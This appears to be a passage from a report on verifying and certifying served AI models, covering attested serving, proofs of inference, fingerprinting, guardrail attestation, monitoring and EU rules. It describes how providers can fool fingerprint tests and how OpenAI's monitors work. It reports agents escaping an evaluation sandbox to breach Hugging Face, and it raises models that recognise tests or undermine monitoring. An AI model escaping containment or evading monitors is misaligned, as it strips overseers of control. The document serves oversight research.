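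For certification, the whole-number version of Larch is another quantized copy, so the evaluator would have to test it and the host would have to serve it.

Song wants providers to keep serving the ordinary version of the model. In FlashProve-Next, the provider records the calculation as it runs and later proves that randomly chosen parts of it were correct, within normal rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss the errors is (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2^−105, which is negligible even if a provider makes an enormous number of attempts.

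Under the default settings, the provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. It can also replace just under half of the words in every answer. Song argues that most real cheating would exceed these limits, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes the whole calculation wrong. That is a reasonable defence if the worry is overcharging, but the pharmacy is also worried about safety, and changing one number in an answer could cause an overdose. Lowering the limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. Even at the default limit, a proof for a model about a thirteenth of Larch's size took 450 seconds.

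*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes checking only one path through the network. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along the path. The user can check the result in about 12 milliseconds. However, an error elsewhere in the network could go unnoticed, and the provider has to reveal some of its weights each time.

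### Tying the proof to the registered model

A valid proof can still fail to match the request it comes with. The host might prove that some model answered some question, then attach the proof to a different customer's request. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores in training.

In one design, the model's publisher first registers a commitment to one checkpoint, meaning one saved version of the weights. Each score comes with a proof and identifiers for the request, the registered checkpoint, the numerical settings and the software that checks the proof. The request identifier is a hash that covers a single-use number and digests of the prompt and the answer being scored. An auditor rejects the score if any identifier differs from what the auditor expects.

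For comparison, Liao and colleagues also built a generic system that proved the calculation but left these details outside the proof. It detected changes to the score or the proof itself but missed six other kinds of substitution, including a different request, a different model commitment, different settings and an old proof used again. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all of them. This comparison used two very small models, but the full system also rejected every attack in tests on models of up to eight billion parameters.

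| Reward model | Input length | Time to produce the proof | Share spent tying it to the registered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 256 tokens | 49.8 seconds | 76% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 94.3 seconds | 59% |
| 3 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 122.9 seconds | 77% |
| 8 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 206.1 seconds | 75% |

Checking a proof takes 1.9 to 5.1 seconds. Most of the work of producing a proof goes into linking the calculation to the registered model, and a certificate depends on that link.

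Larch's evaluator could put such a commitment in the certificate, and the host could prove that its answers came from the committed model. But a reward model returns a single number for each input, whereas Larch writes many tokens. The prototype's proof also begins after the text has been converted into numbers, so another check would be needed to show that the provider converted the customer's actual words.

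### Testing the answers from outside

The pharmacy can use behavioural fingerprinting without the host's help. It sends a set of questions and uses a statistical rule to decide whether the answers look like Larch's. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes one such method, LLMmap, which uses carefully designed questions and estimates how likely each of several known models would be to give the answers received. Because Larch is open, the pharmacy could also pay someone to run a certified copy. It could then ask both systems the same questions many times and test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

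A fingerprint may detect changes to the system prompt, filters or settings as well as the weights, but it can't easily show which of these changed. For example, swapping the model and telling it to be more polite could both alter the fingerprint.

The result is also only probabilistic. Suppose the host sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and the pharmacy asks 40 test questions. The chance that none of them reaches the cheaper model is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Even if two do, the pharmacy has to notice two odd answers among 40. More questions would help, but if the pharmacy ran a test with a 1% false alarm rate every day, it would still wrongly accuse an honest host three or four times a year.

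*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites evidence that methods that see only a model's answers perform much worse than those that examine its weights. It concludes that reliably tracing a model's origins from outside "remains challenging". *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) suggests that a fingerprint can also mislead if the provider swaps models mid-conversation, because the new model may take on the old one's identity.

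Fingerprinting is weakest against a provider that expects it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, report that a provider that knows the testing method can pass with a weaker model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a related case in which a provider updates its system and tunes the new version to match the old one on the questions it expects, though it might not regard this as a substitution. They argue that an outsider could fail to detect the change even with unlimited questions.

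Fingerprinting therefore works best for catching a host's mistakes. If a host loaded the wrong version of Larch by accident, nobody would have tuned that version to pass the test, and a few hundred questions might well reveal it. The pharmacy would first have to check that the host's terms allow such testing, since many providers restrict benchmarking.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Attested serving | Proof of inference | Fingerprinting |
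|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user must trust | The chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machine | The designers of the proof system | Whoever supplies the reference answers |
| Cost | Under 1% for KNOX's signatures, plus up to about 7% for the TEE | 41 to 50 times the original computing for Sable | The price of the test questions |
| Secrecy of the weights | Hidden | Hidden in FlashProve, gradually leaked by Sable | Hidden |
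| What the evidence covers | Each signed answer | Each proved answer, with gaps in FlashProve and FlashProve-Next | The period of the test, with some chance of error |
| Host's cooperation | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

Attested serving is the only one of the three methods with low enough overhead to provide strong evidence for every answer. It would be the sensible default for the pharmacy if the host rents machines from a cloud company instead of running its own, since the known attacks need physical access to the machines. The evidence also arrives with the answer, so the pharmacy's software can discard an unsigned answer before a customer reads it.

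Proofs are more useful for spot checks. Suppose again that the host uses the wrong model for 5% of answers. If the pharmacy waits until the end of the day to demand proofs for 100 randomly chosen answers, the chance that all 100 came from the right model is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At Sable's price, these proofs would cost about $6.40, and less for answers shorter than 4,096 tokens. The host would have to serve the whole-number version of Larch all day, since it couldn't know which answers the pharmacy would pick.

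Liao and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which users get scores at once but wait for the proof before making a payment or another important decision. Delayed proof suits a business dispute better than medical advice, because a proof that fails the next morning would still help an investigator, but a user may already have taken the recommended medicine.

Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation and fingerprinting complementary. If the pharmacy's tests started giving different results while every attestation remained valid, it would know to look at the parts of the service that the attestation didn't cover. Cohere's customers, for example, could use this method to check whether the weights had changed.

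### Proving that a filter ran

Hosts often promise a safety filter as well as a particular model, but users cannot directly confirm that the filter is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to provide evidence that it is.

The developer puts an open-source filter, or guardrail, inside a program that controls everything going into and out of an AI agent. The TEE measures this program before the developer loads the private agent. For each message, the TEE signs the program's measurement with a hash of the user's message and the agent's response. The user can verify, without learning how the agent works, that this filter processed the response.

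Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro hardware. They altered the guardrail's code ten times and the attestation and the response a hundred times each, and verification detected every change.

| Step | With proof | Without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Agent's response to the same messages | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
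| Fact-checking filter | 20.4 seconds | 16.0 seconds |
| Agent's response to the same questions | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds |
| Making the attestation | 0.1 seconds | Not needed |

The system increased waiting time by 34% on average. Users can check an attestation in about five milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. That is 18.5 times as much, but the difference is only about $130 a month.

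Jin and colleagues warn users not to treat proof that the guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe. In their tests, the content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe messages, and the ones it missed would still come with a valid attestation. Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can also study it and look for ways to get harmful text past it. If the surrounding program has a security flaw, the agent might be able to bypass the filter altogether.

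The experiment was also limited because it relied on AI models running outside the TEE. The program in the TEE called one of them, the content filter, through an outside company's API. Another, GPT-5.1, was the agent's underlying model. The attestation therefore shows that the program sent the text to the named filtering service, but not which model that service used to judge it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the outside services. The pharmacy would have the same problem with the filter that it originally had with Larch.

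Running the filter model inside a TEE with a graphics processor, and including a digest of the filter's weights in the attestation, would close this gap. For a simple check on doses, the pharmacy could avoid the problem by filtering Larch's answers on its own computers. An attested filter would help the pharmacy more if Larch could place orders through the host, because the host's software might complete an order before the pharmacy saw any text.

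## Which safety properties can be certified once

Even if every answer that reaches the pharmacy carries signed proof that it came from the certified Larch, running under the configuration the evaluator tested, the pharmacy still has to decide whether anyone should monitor the answers. The fifth premise is that a property needs no monitoring once the evaluator has shown that the model has it, and that the property doesn't lapse with time. Whether the first part is true depends on the property and on what an evaluator can establish before release.

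| Kind of property | Example | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| A fact readable from the files | A program has no means of opening a network connection | Inspecting the files |
| Behaviour on a finite set of inputs | A model adds any two digits and a carry correctly | Testing every input |
| Average behaviour on a stated distribution | Larch refuses about 98.5% of requests like those in its test | A random sample, with a margin of error |
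| No harm under any input or attack | Nobody can get Larch to help with a chemical weapon | None yet for a general-purpose model |

### Facts readable from the files

Some facts about Larch, such as its number of parameters, stay true as long as its bytes stay the same, but they give little information about its behaviour. For ordinary programs, however, a fact about the file can be enough to establish what the program is able to do.

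*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* applies one-time certification to small modules that plan the steps of an AI workflow. A module is supposed to return only a description of an action, such as fetching a web page. A separate program, the interpreter, checks the request against the rules and carries it out. A module that fetches the page itself skips those checks. Scanning the module's code for forbidden functions doesn't reliably prevent this, because a hostile author can write a module that assembles a function's name from pieces of text as it runs. No scanner can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever call a forbidden function.

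The design therefore requires modules to be in WebAssembly, a program format in which a file can call only the outside functions it lists. So the check only has to compare a module's list with a list of approved functions, which takes about 50 microseconds. One example module lists four functions: two read its input, one returns its output and one writes to a log.

When the system loads a module, the gate verifies the signature and the digest, then rereads the list from the file and compares it with the certificate and the current whitelist, so a forged certificate alone would not get a malicious module through. The certificate is barely necessary, since anyone with the file can repeat the whole analysis.

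The guarantee depends on five trusted components, including the gate and the approved functions, which people have so far checked only by reading the code. Users also have to agree with the whitelist. It treats the logging function as having no outside effects, although many programmers would say that writing to a log is an outside effect.

A certified module can still run forever, or send the interpreter a request for a web address that contains a customer's secrets. The system handles these problems at runtime by limiting computing time and checking each request, and the certificate ensures that modules can't avoid these controls. Similarly, Larch's host could try to show that Larch's orders can reach the wholesaler only through a program that checks them.

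### Behaviour on inputs that someone can list

A one-time guarantee can also cover a neural network that only ever receives inputs from a short list. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained an adapter for a 0.8-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic as people do on paper. At each step, the model reads three squares of a sheet, such as two digits and a carry. It then writes a digit, a new carry and the next operation, and nothing else passes to the next step. Ordinary software then moves to the next column.

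This leaves 2,446 possible views, and the model gets every one right. Mohsenvand proves that a model that does so calculates correctly with numbers of any length. The proof assumes that the surrounding software lays out the sums properly, which Mohsenvand tested but did not formally verify.

Sketchpad got all 220 long sums and multiplications right, and GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right. The evidence behind the two scores is very different. Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones, and nobody can list the other problems it would get wrong.

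Even a complete test applies only to the set-up it ran on, because processors round numbers differently. Mohsenvand therefore records a margin for each view, which is the correct token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The smallest margin is 3.02, so the model still answers correctly as long as no score moves by more than 1.5. Coarser rounding can move scores much further. In a 4-bit version of an earlier adapter, some margins fell from +9.4 to −8.9.

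The software on the user's device accepts the certificate only if the digests of all the files match. By default, it then recomputes the 10% of views with the smallest margins. The full check took 3.5 minutes on a laptop, so the default check should take about 20 seconds. Mohsenvand acknowledges that a new graphics processor requires the full check. The default is a reasonable shortcut, but it would miss a fault that affected only views with large margins.

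Larch can't get a guarantee of this kind, because it generates each word from everything that came before. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough for models in general once their steps can read earlier steps. For any such set, one can construct a model that passes every test and then makes a mistake on a longer run. The constructed model has a component that pushes it a little further towards the wrong answer with each step, until it gives that answer. Larch may not contain anything similar, but passing the tests can't rule it out.

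Limiting the length of Larch's input wouldn't help much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

The pharmacy could still give Larch a certified calculator that computes doses from a patient's weight, but Larch would have to work out from the customer's message which numbers to multiply. The conversational version of Sketchpad got this wrong for about 7% of new word problems, and its certificate doesn't cover that step.

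### Measurements that anyone can repeat

Certificates for large models usually record measurements. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) copies each layer of a language model into a simpler program and measures how closely the copy reproduces the original on a chosen set of prompts. The certificate contains the errors, the pass thresholds and the file digests. Anyone can run a small program that repeats the measurements to check the figures.

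Andric calls BlockCert certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and distinguishes them from proofs. A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, while a BlockCert certificate covers only the prompts in its test set. The main experiments used sets of four and ten prompts.

In one experiment, Andric weakened part of one layer in TinyLlama, a small chat model, and the number of harmful requests it refused rose from zero to three out of 12. Anyone who repeats the test should again count three refusals. That would confirm that Andric reported the result correctly, but it would provide no new evidence about how the model handles requests outside those 12.

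Andric also proves a theorem that uses the errors in single layers to limit the error of the whole model, for all inputs that meet its assumptions. For TinyLlama, this limit is many orders of magnitude above the largest error in the tests, because the theorem has to allow for each layer magnifying the errors of earlier layers. In the worst case, each of the five layers Andric analysed could magnify them at least 160,000 times, and these factors multiply. The theorem also needs limits on the layer errors that hold for all inputs, but Andric has only measured those errors on prompts.

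Larch's score of 1,970 refusals is likewise a repeatable measurement. The most it can support is a claim about average behaviour.

### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 customer questions about doses at random, gives them to Larch and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000p)

This chance falls to 5% when 10,000p is about 3, or p is about 0.0003. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that Larch fails on at most about 0.03% of such questions. The more general bound for audit samples would give a weaker limit of about 1.2% at the same confidence, because it doesn't use the fact that there were no failures.

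A service that handled ten million of these questions a day could still give up to 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The true number might be zero, but the test can't confirm that. A pharmacy with 5,000 questions a day could give up to one or two dangerous answers daily. It might accept that risk for questions about opening hours, but probably not for questions about doses.

To lower the limit to one dangerous answer among ten million a day, the evaluator would need 30 million tests with no dangerous answers. Generating the answers would cost only about $3,600 at the graphics processor price that Schnabl and colleagues measured. But at an hour each, writing and checking the questions would take 15,000 years of full-time expert work. The evaluator could use real customers' questions and an automatic grader instead, but the grader would have to catch almost every dangerous answer.

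### Attackers, long tasks and tools

The 0.03% limit doesn't hold for attackers, because they don't draw their requests from the same source as the test. Even an attacker who did could try 10,000 requests. If Larch's true failure rate were 0.03%, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 95%.

New jailbreaks also violate the assumption that failures are independent. A jailbreak that works once will often work again because every copy of Larch has the same weights. If someone publishes one, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the failure rate that day depends on how many do.

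Small failure rates add up over long tasks. If an AI agent takes 1,000 steps and each has a 0.03% chance of going seriously wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. The steps aren't really independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task tends to build on the mistake.

The evaluator could avoid this calculation by testing whole tasks, but the same budget would cover far fewer tests. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 runs in a METR evaluation were independent and free of failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so the real evidence would be weaker.

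OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that evaluations before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish and wrote new evaluations based on the failures, examples it would not have had without watching the model in use.

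Tools add inputs that the user didn't write. An agent that reads web pages or emails can find instructions planted there by an attacker, and no sample of customer questions would include them. Tools also make each failure more serious, since a wrong order is harder to undo than a wrong answer.

Safety engineers deal with such differences by writing a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a system whose training takes the form of a game. The developer has to defend four claims:

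1. Training has come close to a stable solution of the game.
2. A system at such a solution makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate won't drift past a set limit during deployment, when training continues.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

Clean tests of Larch would support only something like the second claim. The fourth depends on what the host lets Larch do.

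### What filters and monitors catch

A filter examines each request or answer as it comes, so nobody has to predict the request in advance. But its detection rate is also an average from a test. The rate can fall sharply on new prompts, as it did in Young's study, and attackers can learn to evade the filter.

Suppose Larch gives 3,000 dangerous answers in ten million and a filter catches 54% of them, the rate that Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3. The other 1,380 get through. The number may be higher, since a disguised request that fools Larch may also fool the filter. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, it stops about 100,000 of them, roughly 60 for every dangerous answer it catches. A nurse whose legitimate questions often go unanswered for this reason may look for a service without a filter.

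Filtering also takes time, especially when the filter checks facts. The pharmacy might run a quick content filter on everything and use the fact-checker only for answers about doses.

OpenAI arranges its internal monitors in stages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The first stage uses probes of a model's internal activity that take little compute. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. A second model then reviews what the probes flag, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an AI investigator reads the agent's full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

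OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the second stage. If the probes always missed some kind of misbehaviour, each instance would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. There would be about a 95% chance of the reviewer receiving at least one of the first 60 instances. Random sampling therefore works well for misbehaviour that a model repeats, but poorly for a single disastrous act.

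OpenAI expanded these monitors after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during that evaluation. When OpenAI later replayed the incident with its current monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face.

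Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI also expanded the monitors after it knew about the incident, so the replay tested them on a case the developer had already seen. A case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. This was fast enough to limit the damage but not to prevent the escape. The same delay would be too long at the pharmacy, where a customer could read a dangerous answer within seconds.

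Fast alarms also need someone with the authority to act on them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under such a rule, false alarms take up staff time or interrupt legitimate work. Setting up the monitoring also interrupted work. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring.

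A capable model might also interfere with its monitors. In hypothetical safety cases for a future model, Anthropic assumes developers can't rule out that the model could undermine monitoring. Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that plans to cheat, which is easier to catch if it states the plan in its reasoning. Unlike tests, monitors cover real work, so a model gains less from behaving well only when it recognises a test.

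Some behaviour checks are much more reliable because they enforce an exact rule. A short program could check each dose in an order against a table and reject any above the maximum. An expert could verify that program once, much as the kernel verifies a network filter, and the host could prove that the program was running, as with an attested guardrail. The program would still have to run on every order, and it couldn't catch a dose that was below the maximum but wrong for the patient.

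### OpenAI's statement on safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

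The guidelines combine three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should also track how often it recognises tests, and set limits beyond which work must stop.
- **Containment.** Developers should use models from their own training runs to attack the isolated environments and find the gaps.
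- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Developers should keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they aren't direct evidence about what Larch's host should do. OpenAI's November post does cover deployment. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During training, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, but alignment and controls on the wider system become more important as more people get access.

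OpenAI does not treat passing an evaluation as a reason to stop monitoring a model, even though it can inspect the model's weights, training data and reasoning, which is more access than almost any outside evaluator has. OpenAI may not follow its own guidelines fully, and one developer's practice doesn't prove that one-time certification is impossible. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the proposal would be enough but considers it far better than current practice if OpenAI actually implements it.

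Larch's developer can't arrange the same protection for everyone, because anyone can run an open-weight model without a monitor. The pharmacy can require its host to provide one, but the nurse would have to install her own, and somebody who wanted Larch's help with a weapon would run the model without one.

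## When a certificate should lapse

The fifth premise also holds that a property, once shown, doesn't lapse with time. The signature on Larch's certificate will still verify in twenty years unless somebody breaks the mathematics behind it, and it will still be true that Larch refused 1,970 of 2,000 requests on the day of the test. But the pharmacy needs to know whether it can rely on that result now, and four kinds of event can mean that it can't.

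| Event | What happens to Larch's certificate | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the evaluator's private key | Readers can't tell genuine certificates from forged ones | Revoke the key and sign the genuine certificates again |
| The evaluator discovers a fault in the test | The score was never reliable | Withdraw the certificate and publish a correction |
| The host changes the system | The score is right, but for a system the host no longer runs | Keep the certificate and test the new system |
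| Someone publishes a new attack | The score was right on the day but is a poor guide to what Larch will do now | Test Larch against the attack and issue an updated certificate |

If someone steals the evaluator's signing key, certificates entered in a transparency log before the theft are still valid, because the log shows when they appeared. However, the evaluator may not know when the theft took place. If one host changes its system, withdrawing the certificate would be a mistake, since other hosts may still run the certified version. New attacks are the hardest case, because they can arise without any error or any change to the certified system, so comparing digests won't reveal a problem.

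### Expiry dates and revocation lists

The evaluator can put an expiry date in the signed statement. The nurse's laptop can check the date offline because her software needs only a clock, although anyone who controls the laptop can set the clock back. The evaluator has to choose the date before knowing what will go wrong. If a problem arises during the certificate's term, and is equally likely to arise on any day, the certificate remains valid for an average of half its term afterwards, which is two years for a four-year certificate and three and a half days for a one-week certificate.

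A model certificate that should lapse needs its own expiry date. Signing it with one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates doesn't make it lapse, because the log entry keeps the signature valid after the signing certificate expires.

The evaluator can end a certificate early by publishing a revocation list, a signed and dated list of the certificates it has withdrawn. Users' software downloads the latest list and rejects any certificate on it. The list should give the reason for each withdrawal, because a stolen key casts doubt on everything signed with it, while a faulty test affects only the certificates based on that test.

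Alternatively, the evaluator could issue certificates that last a week and renew them automatically until it learns of a problem. It wouldn't need a revocation list, since any certificate it stopped renewing would expire within a week. But users might mistake each renewal for a new test. After a year, Larch would have had 52 certificates from one evaluation, so each certificate should show the test date as well as the signature date.

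In a transparency log, the evaluator can add a later entry that supersedes the earlier one. This preserves the history, so a court could establish what the pharmacy could have known in a given month. However, proof that an entry is in the log doesn't show that it is the latest entry about Larch. The operator could organise the log by digest, so that a query for Larch returned the current entry with proof that it was current, but that proof would go out of date too.

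### Why revocation needs a fresh lookup

A certificate can't record its own withdrawal, because the evaluator signed it before the withdrawal. The nurse can learn of a withdrawal only from a later message, which her software has to fetch while she is using Larch. This is a runtime check of the certificate, not of Larch's identity or behaviour.

Her software also needs a rule for when the lookup fails. If it refuses to run Larch without a recent list, she can't use it offline. If it runs Larch anyway, an attacker who controls her network can hide a withdrawal by blocking the list. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a list up to a week old, which limits how long the attacker can hide a withdrawal.

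The pharmacy has an easier task. Its host could fetch a signed status report every day and pass it on, and the pharmacy could reject any report more than a day old. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require anyone to read customers' questions, so a supporter of certificates could accept it without giving up much of the saving. But the report covers only problems that the evaluator already knows about. Somebody has to find them first, by testing Larch again or watching what it does in use.

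Revoking a certificate also doesn't recall weights that people have downloaded. If the evaluator withdrew Larch's certificate, a careful host would stop serving the model, but every existing copy would still run. The developer of a closed model can switch the model off on its own servers.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

When a provider changes a hosted system, users need to know whether the change is large enough to call for a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change". They also found that no provider let outsiders match a response to an evaluation.

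| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals change sharply on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance from earlier answers | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or computing budget | Record and disclose the change by a deadline |

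The component trigger is the easiest to apply because the provider knows when it has edited a prompt. It would have covered the lower reasoning effort and the instruction to keep answers short, two of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in 2026. Users would have learned what had changed, but not that the model's work had become worse.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o fits the scheme less well. A capability trigger based on tests like OpenAI's own would probably have missed the problem. A drift trigger might have detected the change in tone, but it would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation.

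Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Suppose Larch's true refusal rate is 98.5%, and the evaluator tests the unchanged model twice, on separate random sets of 2,000 requests. The two scores will differ by more than half a percentage point about one time in five by chance alone. A threshold of one point reduces false alarms to about one in a hundred comparisons, but it will miss many smaller declines.

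A provider that knows the safety questions in the reference tests can also adjust an update to keep the refusal rate on those questions within the limit, even if the model has become less safe elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test services in good faith for research or auditing.

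All three triggers depend on the provider doing something, so none applies when someone publishes a new way round Larch's refusals. The evaluator could cover new attacks on Larch by promising to test each widely reported method within a fixed time. Most of the expense would be in preparing the attack and grading the results. The proposal leaves open-weight models for future work.

### What EU law requires

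The EU's AI Act provides for expiring certificates for some high-risk AI systems. The Act divides high-risk systems between two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification. Larch is a general-purpose model, so it wouldn't receive one of these certificates, but a product built on it might.

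The certificate comes from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. *Article 44*, as published on the European Commission's page, limits it to five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system. Extending it requires a re-assessment. A four-year certificate issued when ChatGPT first appeared, in November 2022, would have run until November 2026.

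If the notified body finds before the expiry date that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. This rule could cover a new attack on an unchanged system, because it depends on whether the system meets the requirements now.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", even if its current user just keeps using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not require a new one.

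These examples don't help much with language models. A new system prompt is a far smaller change than a new operating system, but it might affect refusals more. The provider also has to decide, at least at first, whether its own change is substantial, and it has to spend time and money on any new assessment.

Many high-risk systems never get a certificate from an outsider. In seven of Annex III's eight categories, the provider assesses its own system. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven.

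An evaluator may also close while its certificates are still in force. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* reproduces the Act's rule that certificates may stay valid for nine months after a notified body stops work, provided another notified body takes responsibility for them. Larch's certificate would need a similar arrangement, since nobody else could withdraw it if the evaluator closed and its private key was lost.

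The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on plans for monitoring systems after sale |
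| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Most other systems already on the market when the requirements begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

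The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, following a plan in the technical documentation. A certificate doesn't remove this duty, so under the Act, assessment before release doesn't replace later checks.

Neither Article 43 nor Article 44 requires a cryptographic link between the assessed system and the one in use. A notified body could include a digest in the certificate, but these articles don't require it to. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that current AI regulation assumes people can identify the assessed system later.

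### Modified general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as Larch. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with its own obligations only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

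A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10^23 for others.

The supplier of Larch-Rx would come nowhere near the lower threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning Larch on 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take

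6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^5 ≈ 4.8 × 10^15 operations,

which is about seven million times below the threshold, although fine-tuning on this scale can be enough to damage a model's safety.

The Commission designed the threshold to decide who has a provider's duties, and imposing all of those duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model on a few short documents would be excessive. But the threshold would be a poor trigger for a new safety test, so a certificate should use a different rule, under which any new weights count as untested.

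The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later development by that provider, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's life. Larch's developer could therefore replace every weight and still have the same model under the Commission's definition, but the new weights would have a different digest and the evaluator would have no test result for them.

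### Rules in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 schedules annual outside audits from 2028. An annual audit is easy to enforce because nobody has to argue about whether a change was substantial, but hosted models can change much more often. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat had ten releases in nineteen months. At that pace, the audited version could be about six releases out of date by the next audit.

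Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, providers instead have to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", according to Ristea and Mavroudis. That term is as open to argument as the EU's. In their 2025 versions, two other California bills would have regulated the checking itself. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

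### Audits that continue after release

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "living assessments, not stale PDFs" as an alternative to one-off certification for companies with the most advanced models. Auditors would examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, and report one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can have in the findings. The project's lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits.

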